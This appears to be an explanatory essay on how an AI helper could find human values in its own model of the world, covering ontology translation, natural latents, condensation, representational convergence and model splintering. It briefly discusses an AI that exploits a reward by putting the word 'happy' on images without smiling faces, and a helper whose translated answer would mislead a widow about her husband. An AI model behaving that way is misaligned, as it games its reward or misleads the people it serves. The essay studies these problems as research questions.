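Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesianism, handles this vagueness by using sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. An agent judges each option by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy compares this to an adversary choosing the distribution. The detailed hypotheses can still use ordinary probabilities.

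The drawback is that the ontology can never change, so a designer has to make it vague enough at the start to fit whatever the agent might later discover. But the vaguer it is, the less it constrains $\iota$. For example, two hypotheses about Ana's box could agree on everything observable but swap what "ring" and "copy" refer to, and both would be admissible.

Kosoy examined such cases in 2019, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. An agent might have two actions and observe the same thing whichever it takes. Under one hypothesis, the first action always earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing. Under the other, the rewards are reversed. No experiment can show which hypothesis is right, so an agent that starts out considering them equally likely will always expect a reward of 0.5 per step.

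The 2019 essay avoids this by assigning rewards to the observable consequences of everything the agent could do. Two states that no experiment could tell apart must then have the same reward. Such a reward applies to every model without translation, and Kosoy proved that some experiment can always provide an unbiased estimate of it. The agent doesn't have to see the reward as it earns it. Someone who donates to prevent malaria abroad may never see the result, but it could be measured. Kosoy saw no reason to expect de Blanc's translated utilities to satisfy this condition.

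But the condition excludes some things that people seem to value. If life in Nozick's machine would look exactly like real life whatever a person did, the condition requires the two to be worth the same. In the simplest model of death, an agent observes nothing new after it dies. Every future after its death then has the same reward, so a bodyguard robot would have no reason to step in front of a bullet. Kosoy suggests some ways around this, but each has drawbacks.

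The fixed-ontology model lets rewards depend on differences that nobody can observe, so it can represent Ana's preference for the real ring. But it brings back the problem that the agent may never learn which action serves that preference. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn in such cases.

### When no good map exists

| | De Blanc | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the map | A program that searches for it | Whoever writes the agent's hypotheses |
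| When | Once both models are available | Before the agent learns anything |
| What happens if no good map exists | The program returns the least bad map it finds | The agent can't consider the hypothesis |

De Blanc suggests that programmers could list a family of possible models and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on, so the difference in timing is smaller than it looks. The programmers would still have to think of those models. Similarly, in Kosoy's model, someone has to supply a suitable $\iota$ for every hypothesis. For a hypothesis about sleep and hormones, they would already have to know which states count as happy.

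De Blanc's agent can adopt any model that predicts well, but it may end up pursuing the wrong thing. A poor score for the map would be a warning, though he sets no threshold at which the agent should stop trusting it. Kosoy's agent keeps its goal but may be unable to believe the truth. Suppose that in the widow's model the ghost is always either content or restless. De Blanc's method has to translate every state of the robot's model into some mixture of the two, so the robot would calculate how content the ghost is from the positions of the teacups. Under Kosoy's method, the robot could never consider the possibility that the house isn't haunted unless the designer had included a state with no ghost.

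## When does another mind's model contain the variable a person cares about?

De Blanc's search for a map can succeed only if the helper's model contains something that corresponds to what Ana values, and good predictions alone don't ensure that it does. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out in 1975 that two theories could make exactly the same predictions and still have very different contents.

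Suppose Ana expects two letters from her friend and uses the probabilities from the first example. She thinks the letters tend to resemble each other because both depend on $H$, her friend's happiness. A helper's model could have no variable for happiness. It could give the first letter a 0.75 probability of being cheerful, and the second a probability of 0.82 if the first is cheerful and 0.54 if the first is gloomy. This model gives each possible pair of letters the same probability as Ana's does, so no pair could be evidence for one model over the other.

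### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of the latents in another agent's model. Their answer depends on two conditions. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the evidence, such as two letters. A latent variable $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if it accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that they are independent given $\Lambda$:

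$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

It satisfies *redundancy* if either part is enough to work it out, meaning that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has reached equilibrium in a closed container. Two well-separated regions of the gas have the same temperature, so a careful measurement of either one reveals it. Once someone knows the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in the other.

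The theorem concerns two agents who assign the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$, and whose latents each satisfy mediation. The first agent's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whichever latent the second uses, if and only if the first agent's latent is natural.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose the second agent's latent left two values of $\Lambda$ possible, say hot and cold. Since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that latent, $X_1$ could sometimes indicate hot while $X_2$ indicated cold. But redundancy requires them always to indicate the same value, so the second agent's latent must determine the value of $\Lambda$.

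For the other direction, the second agent could use $X_1$ as its latent. This satisfies mediation, because an agent that knows $X_1$ has nothing left to learn about $X_1$ from $X_2$. So if $\Lambda$ has to be a function of whatever latent the second agent uses, it must be a function of $X_1$. By the same argument, it must also be a function of $X_2$, so it satisfies redundancy. The helper with no variable for happiness uses $X_1$ as its latent in this way, since it predicts the second letter from the first.

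### Two thousand coin flips

Real variables seldom meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. They measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the flip of a fair coin. If a latent $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, and each part of the evidence leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ of uncertainty about another variable $\Lambda'$, then $\Lambda$ leaves at most

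$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$.

In their example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Here $\Lambda$ is the coin's bias and $\Lambda'$ is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}} = 0$.

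The second batch nearly always has the same winner as the first. The exception is a coin that is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the winner is in real doubt only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half. That has a probability of about 0.06, and the doubt then amounts to about one bit, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. An exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem therefore guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner. (The true limit is 0.058, because the first batch determines its own winner exactly and contributes no error.)

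The winner is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If Carol knows only that heads won, she can still learn a lot about the second batch by finding out that the first had 900 heads.

### Letters, plaques and ghosts

Ana's $H$ satisfies mediation in her own model, because the letters have no other cause in common, but it falls well short of redundancy. Before any letter arrives, she has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether her friend is happy, and one letter reduces this only to 0.69 bits on average. Twice 0.69 is more than the 0.88 bits she started with, so the theorem guarantees nothing here.

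More letters reduce the uncertainty. If her friend's happiness stays the same over 40 letters, Ana can treat the first 20 as $X_1$ and the rest as $X_2$. Each batch then leaves about 0.016 bits of uncertainty in $H$. Any helper that predicts the batches as she does, and whose own variables explain what the batches have in common, must have variables that determine $H$ to within about 0.03 bits. Those variables could be sleep, hormones and bank balance, or something Ana has never heard of. This answers the worry that a better model might leave out happiness, at least for happiness that lasts and has visible effects.

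| Hidden variable | Parts of the evidence | Explains what the parts share? | Recoverable from either part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a gas | Two distant regions | Very nearly | Very nearly |
| Which side of Carol's coin wins | Two batches of 1,000 flips | No | Nearly always |
| Friend's happiness | Two letters | Yes | No |
| Friend's lasting happiness | Two batches of 20 letters | Yes | Very nearly |
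| Whether a name is aboard a departed spacecraft | Any two later observations | Yes, as they share nothing related to it | No |

The last row is a more serious difficulty. The cases of the plaque, the missing brother and the grandmother's ring are good evidence about what people value because the person will never see any trace of the truth. For the same reason, they fail the redundancy condition. The same is true of the private happiness of a stranger, or of a friend who writes cheerfully no matter how they feel.

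If a variable fails redundancy, some possible mind could predict the evidence without it, but a helper might still have the variable in its model. A general concept can be natural even when a particular fact stated in terms of it is not. A helper could learn what plaques and spacecraft are from thousands of other examples, and then represent the question of whether this plaque is aboard this spacecraft, even though no evidence would ever answer it.

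The theorem also requires the two agents to agree about $X_1$ and $X_2$. They can disagree about everything else, so the helper can know much more than Ana. But if the helper knows that Ana's friend is ill and expects gloomier letters, the guarantee no longer covers the letters. Wentworth raised the question of near agreement in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Suppose one agent thinks that two random strings of a million zeros and ones are unrelated. Another agrees, except that it sees a 1 in 1,024 chance that the strings are identical. Their predictions are almost the same, but the first agent needs no latent. The second expects the strings to share about 977 bits of information on average, and needs a latent to explain that.

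Even when the guarantee holds, it establishes only that a function exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Such a function would exist even for a helper that had only stored every letter, since $H$ can be calculated from enough letters.

The function also may not lead to what the person had in mind. Suppose the widow believes her husband's ghost is restless on nights when the house creaks both upstairs and downstairs, and that she can tell from either set of creaks. The helper predicts the same creaks but attributes them to the wind. The ghost's mood is a natural latent in her model, so the theorem guarantees that the helper can calculate it, and the helper will do so from the weather. "The ghost is content" then translates as "the night is calm". The two statements carry the same information, but the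 widow presumably doesn't care about the wind.

The worked examples in *Natural Latents* are gases, coins, dice, and systems in which some features change much more slowly than others. None of these is something people value for its own sake. To show that friendship, loyalty or beauty is a natural latent, someone would have to name two bodies of evidence, show that each is enough to identify the concept, and show that the two have nothing else in common. The last step looks hard for friendship, because old friends also share a history, habits and often a hometown. In an update to *The Plan*, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold but says the main focus of the research moved in 2025 to finding the next foothold.

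### Condensation

Most things share more than one hidden variable. Two of the friend's letters might share a mood, a handwriting style and a complaint about the landlord, while a third shares only the handwriting. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with many hidden variables at once, each of which may bear on only some observations.

Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the aim is to minimize the total text fetched. If two subjects both need differential equations, the equations should go in a separate notebook tagged for both subjects. Otherwise the clerk has to fetch the same material twice for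 a visitor who asks about both.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small numerical example. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. Three words are then drawn independently at random from that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The topic takes one bit to specify, and each word takes one more. The table shows how many bits a clerk must fetch under three filing systems.

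| Words the visitor asks about | Least possible | Each word filed separately | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the system that files the topic under all three words reaches the minimum every time, so it is a perfect condensation. The topic is also a natural latent, because it can be determined from any one word and the words are independent given the topic.

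Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same data must agree in the following sense. For any set of observations, the latents that bear on all of them in one condensation collectively determine the latents that do so in the other, and vice versa. These latents may also bear on observations outside the set. A more general theorem limits how far imperfect condensations can disagree. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case.

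The extra generality doesn't help with the plaque, because in a perfect condensation every observation that a latent bears on must be enough to reveal it, so the latent must still be redundant. Sometimes no perfect condensation exists, or even a close approximation to one. One example is two fair coins and a lamp that is on when the coins match. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. Recording each in its own notebook takes three bits, though two would be enough. A friend's feeling could have the same structure if it shows only when someone compares what the friend writes with what the friend does.

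Eisenstat has since proposed a looser standard in *Research directions in condensation*, where revealing a latent takes many observations. His example is a bag of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of two rolls and it takes many sums to reveal how a die is biased. He calls this example artificial and asks for better ones. He also sees a difficulty with latents of similar scale, such as the rough shape of a tree and the shape of one of its branches. Ideally, the theory would recover the tree's shape without using the branch, but a large branch makes up much of the tree. Ana's concept of happiness may have this problem, because a good year consists largely of good months, and it is unclear how to separate her mood from her lasting contentment.

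Kirchner ran the first tests of the score on language models, using features from their internal activity as the notebooks. In artificial data with seven planted concepts, features from a sparse autoencoder got 86 percent of the way to the ideal score. They also did best on the opening words of children's stories. But on a task where the model had to recognize which of 50 words was being repeated, principal component analysis, a much older statistical method, did better. The autoencoder had split one 50-way choice into many yes-or-no features. Kirchner did not test the claim that matters for translating Ana's values, which is that two good condensations of the same data agree.

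### Do neural networks learn the same concepts?

The theorems describe ideal agents, but researchers can directly compare neural networks that different people trained on different data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or from text. Its main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, the researchers found the 10 others that an image model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

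Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score as more similar by chance. Wider layers raise some scores even for unrelated networks, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with network size, but the overlap between lists of neighbors still rose.

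Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more pictures in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For one pair of models, the overlap was 0.135 with 1,024 pictures, against about 0.01 by chance, and it fell to 0.008 with 15 million. When a small collection has only two cars, both models might pick one as the other's neighbor. In a large collection, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. Better language models and richer captions didn't remove this difference.

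In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) defended a wider convergence. They linked all the items in each model in the shortest possible network and found that more capable models shared more of these links. When they also required the distances along the links to match, the trend flattened. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88 percent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so the measure adds little to the original one.

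Shi and colleagues think the studies disagree mostly because they test for different strengths of agreement. Identical distances imply identical neighbors, but not the reverse. They also attribute part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to the larger collection, in which the 10 nearest pictures are much closer to the original, so the comparison tests finer distinctions. And they show that Gröger and colleagues' correction can erase a real trend when it is applied to the best match among many layers. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge on the same overall arrangement, but agreement on coarse categories has survived all of these tests.

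Some of the similarity may also have nothing to do with learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models were more similar to one another than trained models were, so their shared architecture was enough to make them alike. Trained models were similar mainly in how they processed their input, and they were most similar on the hard problems that they tended to get wrong.

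### People and machines

Agreement between two machines would help Ana only if they also agreed with her. *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members* (Rane, Lake and Griffiths, 2026) tested whether AI systems agree with people about categories, using odd questions such as whether an olive is a vehicle. A model can answer "Is a car a vehicle?" by recalling something in its training data, but hardly anyone has written about whether olives are vehicles. The researchers took objects from a classic psychological study of categories and asked both people and AI systems whether each object belonged in its own category and in the others.

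Some systems classified "words" as vehicles and as clothing, several vegetables as fruit, and things that aren't weapons as weapons. The fruit answers may follow the botanical definition rather than reflect confusion. The others are harder to excuse, and Rane and colleagues show that such mismatches can lead to problematic behavior. A system told to keep weapons away from someone needs roughly the same concept of a weapon as the person who gave the instruction.

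Models seem to match people less well on abstract concepts than on concrete ones. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared the colors that people and vision-language models associate with words. For foods, animals and plants, the best models often matched people's choices as closely as people matched one another. Like people, they picked an idealized, saturated yellow for a banana. For words like "hope" and "danger", which have no color of their own, the models' choices differed widely from people's.

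*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a similar difference when three leading language models listed properties of abstract concepts. The models produced more word associations than people did, fewer emotions, and fewer inner states, which are what Ana means by happiness. Their answers were also much more like one another's than like people's, even though the models came from different companies. So even strong agreement among models is poor evidence that they have arrived at human concepts.

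These experiments show which concepts models apply when they answer questions. The natural-latent theorem guarantees only that some function of a model's variables would recover the concept, which is a weaker claim and could hold even for a model that gives strange answers about olives. To check it, researchers would have to find a function of the model's internal activity that reproduces people's judgments, including judgments about cases far from the examples used to find the function. As with other maps between models, the function would also have to be simple.

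## What should a helper do when the valued thing does not exist as pictured?

Suppose researchers found a simple function of a helper's variables that matched every judgment the widow makes about her husband's ghost. The helper could then predict when she would call the ghost content, but it couldn't do anything for the ghost, because there isn't one. Ana's problem is different if her friend becomes depressed, because the friend's bad sleep, tiredness and low mood are real. Ana pictures one underlying illness causing these symptoms, but there may be no single illness behind them.

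Abram Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* discusses both concepts that refer to nothing, like the widow's, and concepts that turn out to refer to several linked things, like Ana's.

### One illness or several linked symptoms

Psychologists often explain correlations among test answers by positing a factor, a latent variable that influences all of them. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) describe two ways to interpret a factor. It can be a real cause, like the temperature that makes several imprecise thermometers agree, or only a summary, like an economic index, which doesn't cause any of the figures it combines. Many researchers treat general intelligence as a real cause. Van der Maas and colleagues object that a century of research has produced no agreement on what it is, and show that separate abilities that help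 one another develop can produce exactly the same correlations.

Depression raises the same question. *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System* (Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2016) models it as a network of symptoms that affect one another directly. For example, one night of bad sleep is enough to make some people tired. On this view, the linked symptoms make up the depression. *A Network Perspective on the Comorbidity of Personality Disorders and Mental Disorders* compares this to the canine family, which consists of wolves, foxes and dogs but doesn't cause them.

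Suppose insomnia, fatigue and low mood follow bell curves, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. In Ana's model, a hidden illness $D$ accounts for half the variation in each symptom. The helper's model has no $D$. Instead, each symptom equals 0.2 times the sum of the other two, plus a random influence of its own. Both models imply correlations of exactly 0.5, so watching the symptoms can't show which is right, but treating one of them could.

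| If a treatment lowers insomnia by one point | Ana's model | Helper's model |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | No change | Falls by 0.25 |
| Low mood | No change | Falls by 0.25 |
| Total of the three symptoms | Falls by 1 | Falls by 1.5 |
| Hidden illness $D$ | No change | No such variable |

Demski points out that a latent variable can be a practical tool or a claim about what exists. $D$ is worth having as a tool if it shortens the description, speeds up the calculation or fits the data at least as well as a model without it. If $D$ is a claim about what exists, it posits a further fact about the world, which could in principle be different even if every symptom stayed the same. A problem arises when a mind adopts a variable because it is convenient and then comes to value it. If Ana cares about $D$, she will think the sleep treatment leaves the real problem untouched.

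Evidence can lead people to accept that something they treated as a convenient assumption is real. Stern (2013) writes in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* that critics of the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann dismissed atoms as "metaphysical" because nobody could observe them directly. In 1905, Albert Einstein used Boltzmann's approach to explain visible fluctuations that no other theory could account for.

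For depression, the evidence is still mixed. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* notes that supporters of the network theory partly justify its causal links by saying that they make sense, which critics could reasonably call weak evidence. In *Mental Health Professionals' Attitudes Towards the Network Theory of Mental Disorders*, Schumacher and Kriston (2026) asked 257 professionals, mostly in Germany, to rate statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). On average, they were neutral on whether most symptoms share an underlying cause (−0.1) but agreed that treatment should target the underlying cause (1.5), so they seem to value treating something they aren't sure exists.

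### Losing the ghosts

It doesn't always matter if the valued thing doesn't exist. If someone wants any ghosts in a house to be content, and the house has no ghosts, a helper doesn't need to do anything about that wish.

Demski therefore imagines people for whom ghosts matter much more. They explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways of keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. If the helper could predict how these people would change their values on learning that ghosts don't exist, it could act on that prediction. But suppose they wouldn't trust their own reaction, because they would expect to be confused and upset, and would want to think carefully before deciding what still mattered.

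People who learn that ghosts don't exist could keep their values and drop ghosts as the explanation. This makes sense if they were already honest and only later used ghosts to explain why. But under the same policy, they would also keep leaving food on graves for ghosts that don't exist.

They could instead drop every value they had justified by ghosts. That takes their stated reasons seriously, but they would still value pleasure, beauty and dancing while caring little about truth or family. Presumably, few of them would welcome this if someone described it to them beforehand.

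Or they could go through their values one at a time, keeping those they would have come to hold anyway and discarding those that the belief in ghosts had distorted. This seems the most sensible response, but it is hard to know what they would have valued if they had never believed in ghosts, and the answer may depend on what they would have believed instead. Demski concludes that they need philosophical help, and regards this as central to the problem.

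Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the danger is exaggerated. He describes values as many separate influences on a person's decisions, which he calls shards, and only a few of these depend on the ghost. A parent who pulls a child away from a fire isn't consulting a theory about ancestors, so that impulse should survive if the parent stops believing the theory. Turner accepts that someone could invent a mind whose values nearly all depended on one variable that matches nothing real, but he doesn't find that especially worrying.

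This reply works well for ghosts, because the reasons people give often differ from what motivates them. It is less reassuring about depression, since many of Ana's decisions about her friend may well depend on that concept. Demski worries more broadly that hardly anything people value is a basic item of physics. One reader of Wentworth's original post answered that someone can want more tables even if tables aren't basic items of physics. The reader proposed that the helper find out what concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and use the result. Demski agreed, but said that many researchers at the time wanted an AI to use its own concepts instead.

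### Witches, phlogiston, water and atoms

Philosophers have faced a similar question about science. Some discoveries show that a thing doesn't exist, while others show only that people were wrong about it. Chemists once thought that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston. When Antoine Lavoisier showed that they take in oxygen, chemists eventually concluded that phlogiston didn't exist. Lavoisier also helped to show that water is a compound and not an element, but nobody concluded that water didn't exist. Scientists also kept believing in atoms after discovering that they can be split, even though the name means "uncuttable".

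David Lewis held that a theoretical term refers to whatever fits people's theory about it closely enough, and nothing comes close to fitting the theory of phlogiston. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued instead that a word such as "water" refers to the stuff people were dealing with when they began to use it, even if many of their beliefs about it were false. This explains why people kept believing in water when their theories of it changed, but it makes phlogiston harder to dismiss, because the chemists who believed in it were dealing with something too. Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that when Joseph Priestley wrote about breathing "dephlogisticated air", the phrase referred to oxygen.

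Even a settled theory of reference wouldn't tell a helper what to do. Most people would say that there were no witches, but someone could argue that witches existed and had no magical powers, because courts once applied the word "witch" to real people. On either view, a helper should treat a magistrate's wish to punish witches the same way. The magistrate wanted to punish people for doing harm by magic, and the accused had done no such thing, so the wish gives no reason to punish them.

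A value carries over to what actually exists if that thing has the feature that made people care. If Ana wants the depression gone because her friend is suffering, her concern carries over easily to a network of symptoms, because the suffering is still there. The widow's concern doesn't carry over to the creaks in her house, because she cares about her husband's company and the creaks, though real, can't provide it.

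### Reporting an error

Unlike de Blanc's program, Wentworth's approach would report an error when nothing in the helper's model corresponds to the person's variable. Wentworth expects errors to be fairly rare, because he thinks different minds tend to find the same useful patterns in the world. He concedes there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors that remain.

Reporting an error is better than making a confident mistake, because the helper can then stop and ask. But it is hard to decide when to report one. A test based only on how well the variables match would accept calculating the ghost's mood from the wind, as in the earlier example. For depression, the obvious match for Ana's $D$ is the total of the three symptoms, but the correlation between $D$ and that total is only 0.87 in her model. A strict test would therefore accept the ghost and reject depression, when it should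 do the opposite.

A good match between a person's concept and something real can also make an answer misleading. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* considers how to answer someone whose question rests on a mistaken picture of the world. A helper could answer what the question was getting at and keep translating, or it could steer the person toward concepts that refer to something real, though this can require a lot of explanation first. If the widow asks whether her husband is at peace tonight, a helper that translates might check the wind and say yes. She would take this as news of her husband, even though the answer is correct only under the helper's translation.

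Demski thinks the translation approach is close but not quite right. A good translation may not exist, and Demski would like the helper's goal itself to make it fail gracefully in that case, without a special rule. It is also unclear why Ana should want her values translated using whichever map fits best.

### The better psychiatrist

Demski starts instead from what Ana can judge for herself. Suppose she meets a psychiatrist with a doctorate in research psychology, a good grasp of philosophy and a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Even if she doesn't understand the theory, she could reasonably trust the psychiatrist's judgment over her own about how depressed her friend is.

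Her own model can represent this trust. Suppose that, after reading her friend's letters, she thinks her friend is depressed with probability 0.2. She also thinks that the psychiatrist gets such cases right nine times in ten, whether or not the person is depressed. If the psychiatrist diagnoses depression, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.69.$$

Ana changes her mind without learning what the psychiatrist's model contains. Demski proposes that a helper should pursue people's values using models that those people judge to track what they care about. In Ana's model, the helper's estimate should be correlated with whether her friend is really depressed, not just with Ana's own estimate.

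This addresses both Ana's limited thinking and her crude concepts, because a model that tracks depression better than she does can make up for both. Demski adds that tracking the variable may not be necessary, since people might decide it is best to abandon the concept of depression and restate their values in other terms. Wentworth liked the proposal and thinks some version of it is needed at some level, so he and Demski disagree less than it first appears.

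The widow is a harder case because she may believe that a medium tracks her husband's ghost better than she does, and that a helper with a wind gauge doesn't track it at all. By her current standards, the helper should adopt the medium's model. Demski's proposal therefore needs a way to distinguish the standards she has now from those she would endorse after careful thought.

### When one concept becomes two

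Stuart Armstrong calls the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal "model splintering". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he places such breakdowns on a continuum, from a car painted a new color, which is obviously still a car, to a change in a whole picture of the world, after which it may be unclear how to apply the old concepts. Energy has one clear successor in relativity, but the everyday idea of temperature has at least two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

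In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI earns reward for images labeled "happy". At first, every image with that label shows a smiling face, so the AI doesn't need to decide whether the reward is for the face or the word. Once it can edit the text, it can put the word on an image without a smiling face. Armstrong's team built a benchmark in which an AI has to notice that the word and the face no longer always appear together, and generate several possible interpretations of the reward.

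A goal splinters when there is no natural way to restate it in a more detailed model, or when there are several that conflict in situations that could actually occur. Ana's goal of ending her friend's depression may splinter this way. In the model of Cramer and colleagues, strong connections between symptoms make a person vulnerable because a little more stress can suddenly tip them into a depressed state, which may persist after the stress eases. When the connections are weak, symptoms rise and fall smoothly with stress. "Less depression" could therefore mean fewer symptoms now or weaker connections between them.

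Suppose a helper scores two treatments on both meanings, using invented numbers on a common scale.

| Treatment | Fewer symptoms now | Weaker connections | Average | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping pills | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Therapy | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

A helper that treats the two meanings as equally likely would choose the pills. A cautious helper that judges each option by its worse score would choose therapy, which does some good under either meaning. Armstrong recommends this kind of caution when a goal splinters, and thinks that is a good time to ask people what they want. Asking would help Ana, who may have a clear preference once someone explains the difference. If people's own values have splintered too, asking more questions may not be enough.

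The main advantage of this approach is that it identifies when to be careful. An agent that only shifts probability from an old theory to a new one may not notice that its goal has become ambiguous. But the definition depends on which restatements count as natural, and Armstrong has no precise account of that. His mathematical framework is so general that he can easily construct examples where the method works and others where it fails, so he thinks experiments will matter more than theory.

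Armstrong doesn't believe human values have a true essence to discover. He sees this as no reason for either hope or despair, because people have often extended their values reasonably well without one. His favorite example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what its writers intended.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, goes further and objects to talking about values as a precise target at all. If someone lights incense for ghosts, a helper could attribute this to concern for the ghosts, a wish to fit in or a liking for incense. Some of these explanations look at least a little like values, and they may imply different ways to help, given that ghosts don't exist. Steiner compares the choice to approximating $\pi$ with a fraction: 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is closer, and 355/113 is closer still, but none is the one correct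 fraction.

The comparison is slightly awkward, because $\pi$ itself is an exact target. Wentworth replies that having many descriptions doesn't rule out a definite target. If an engineer wrote a utility function into a robot, an observer could describe the robot as atoms, circuits or code and read different goals into it at each level, but "the utility function the engineer wrote" would still be unambiguous. That is true of the robot, but nobody wrote a utility function into Ana. The clinicians who doubted a shared cause and still wanted to treat it are some evidence for Steiner's view.

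### Whose beliefs should the helper use?

Demski argues that a helper should combine Ana's values with her prior instead of its own beliefs, even if its beliefs are better. Her prior is the set of probabilities she starts with before seeing the evidence, and it determines how she would respond to that evidence. Suppose an AI has learned Ana's utility function perfectly but believes that the moon is made of blue cheese. Ana would have good reason not to trust its plans. If she does have good reason to trust the AI's learned model, then an AI that reasons from her prior will come to trust that model too, so she loses nothing by having it use her prior.

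A helper can start from someone's prior without sharing their current beliefs. Suppose the widow starts out 90 percent sure that the ghost causes the creaks, and the helper compares the creaks with the wind on 10 nights. By her own standards, each night's result is half as likely if the ghost is responsible as if the wind is, and the nights are independent. Updating on all 10 results turns her odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the ghost into 9 to 1,024, so a helper using her prior would give the ghost a probability below 1 percent.

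When Demski first proposed something like this, many readers disliked it. One wrote, "I REALLY don't want that or anything like that." People's beliefs are often inconsistent, biased or wrong, and a powerful AI that reasoned from them could do a lot of damage. Another reader preferred an AI that used its own beliefs but asked for clarification whenever its plan differed too much from what people would approve of.

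Demski argues that the helper should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, rather than one copied from their brains or behavior. People have some experience of learning that things they valued don't exist, and they have opinions about better and worse ways to respond. The helper should learn and apply those opinions. This answers the objection about bad beliefs, but it makes the prior much harder to find, because nobody can observe the result of reflection that hasn't happened. The compromise of asking for clarification is easier to build, but like ranking actions, it fails when people can't foresee what a plan would do.

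Vanessa Kosoy also wants the helper to use the person's prior, so that switching the helper on is rational from that person's point of view. But Kosoy notes that to infer the person's prior and utility function from their behavior, the helper has to assume that the person acts nearly optimally given that prior. If the person does, Kosoy finds it hard to see how an AI with the same prior could do any better.

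Kosoy answers that the AI can have different actions and observations from the person's. The helper in the widow's house does better than she does because it has a wind gauge. A computer can also count as equipment, since running a program is an action and reading its output is an observation. Greater intelligence is then a special case of better equipment, and the AI can in effect consider hypotheses that the person could not.

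This resolves the puzzle for an ideal reasoner, but people don't act nearly optimally, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how hard it is to separate their mistakes from their values. Evidence also can't change a prior of exactly 1. If the widow were completely certain that the ghost existed, and still endorsed that certainty after careful reflection, a helper using her prior would keep trying to please the ghost no matter how many nights the helper measured the wind.

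## Are a person's values themselves hidden from them?

Ana's values are hard for a helper to infer, but they may also be hard for Ana to infer. She could be certain that her friend is happy and still not know how much that matters to her compared with her own career. Her values would then be hidden from her, much as her friend's happiness usually is.

The hidden-variable account concerns only the inputs to a person's values, though it is easy to confuse with the idea that the values themselves are hidden from the person. Ana can value a hidden variable whether or not she knows she values it.

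| | Knows what they value | Has to find out what they value |
|---|---|---|
| Values hidden variables | Wentworth's ideal agent, which has a fixed utility function | Ana, unsure how much her friend's happiness matters to her |
| Values only their own experiences | A hedonist who knows that only pleasure counts | Someone unsure whether they prefer calm or excitement |

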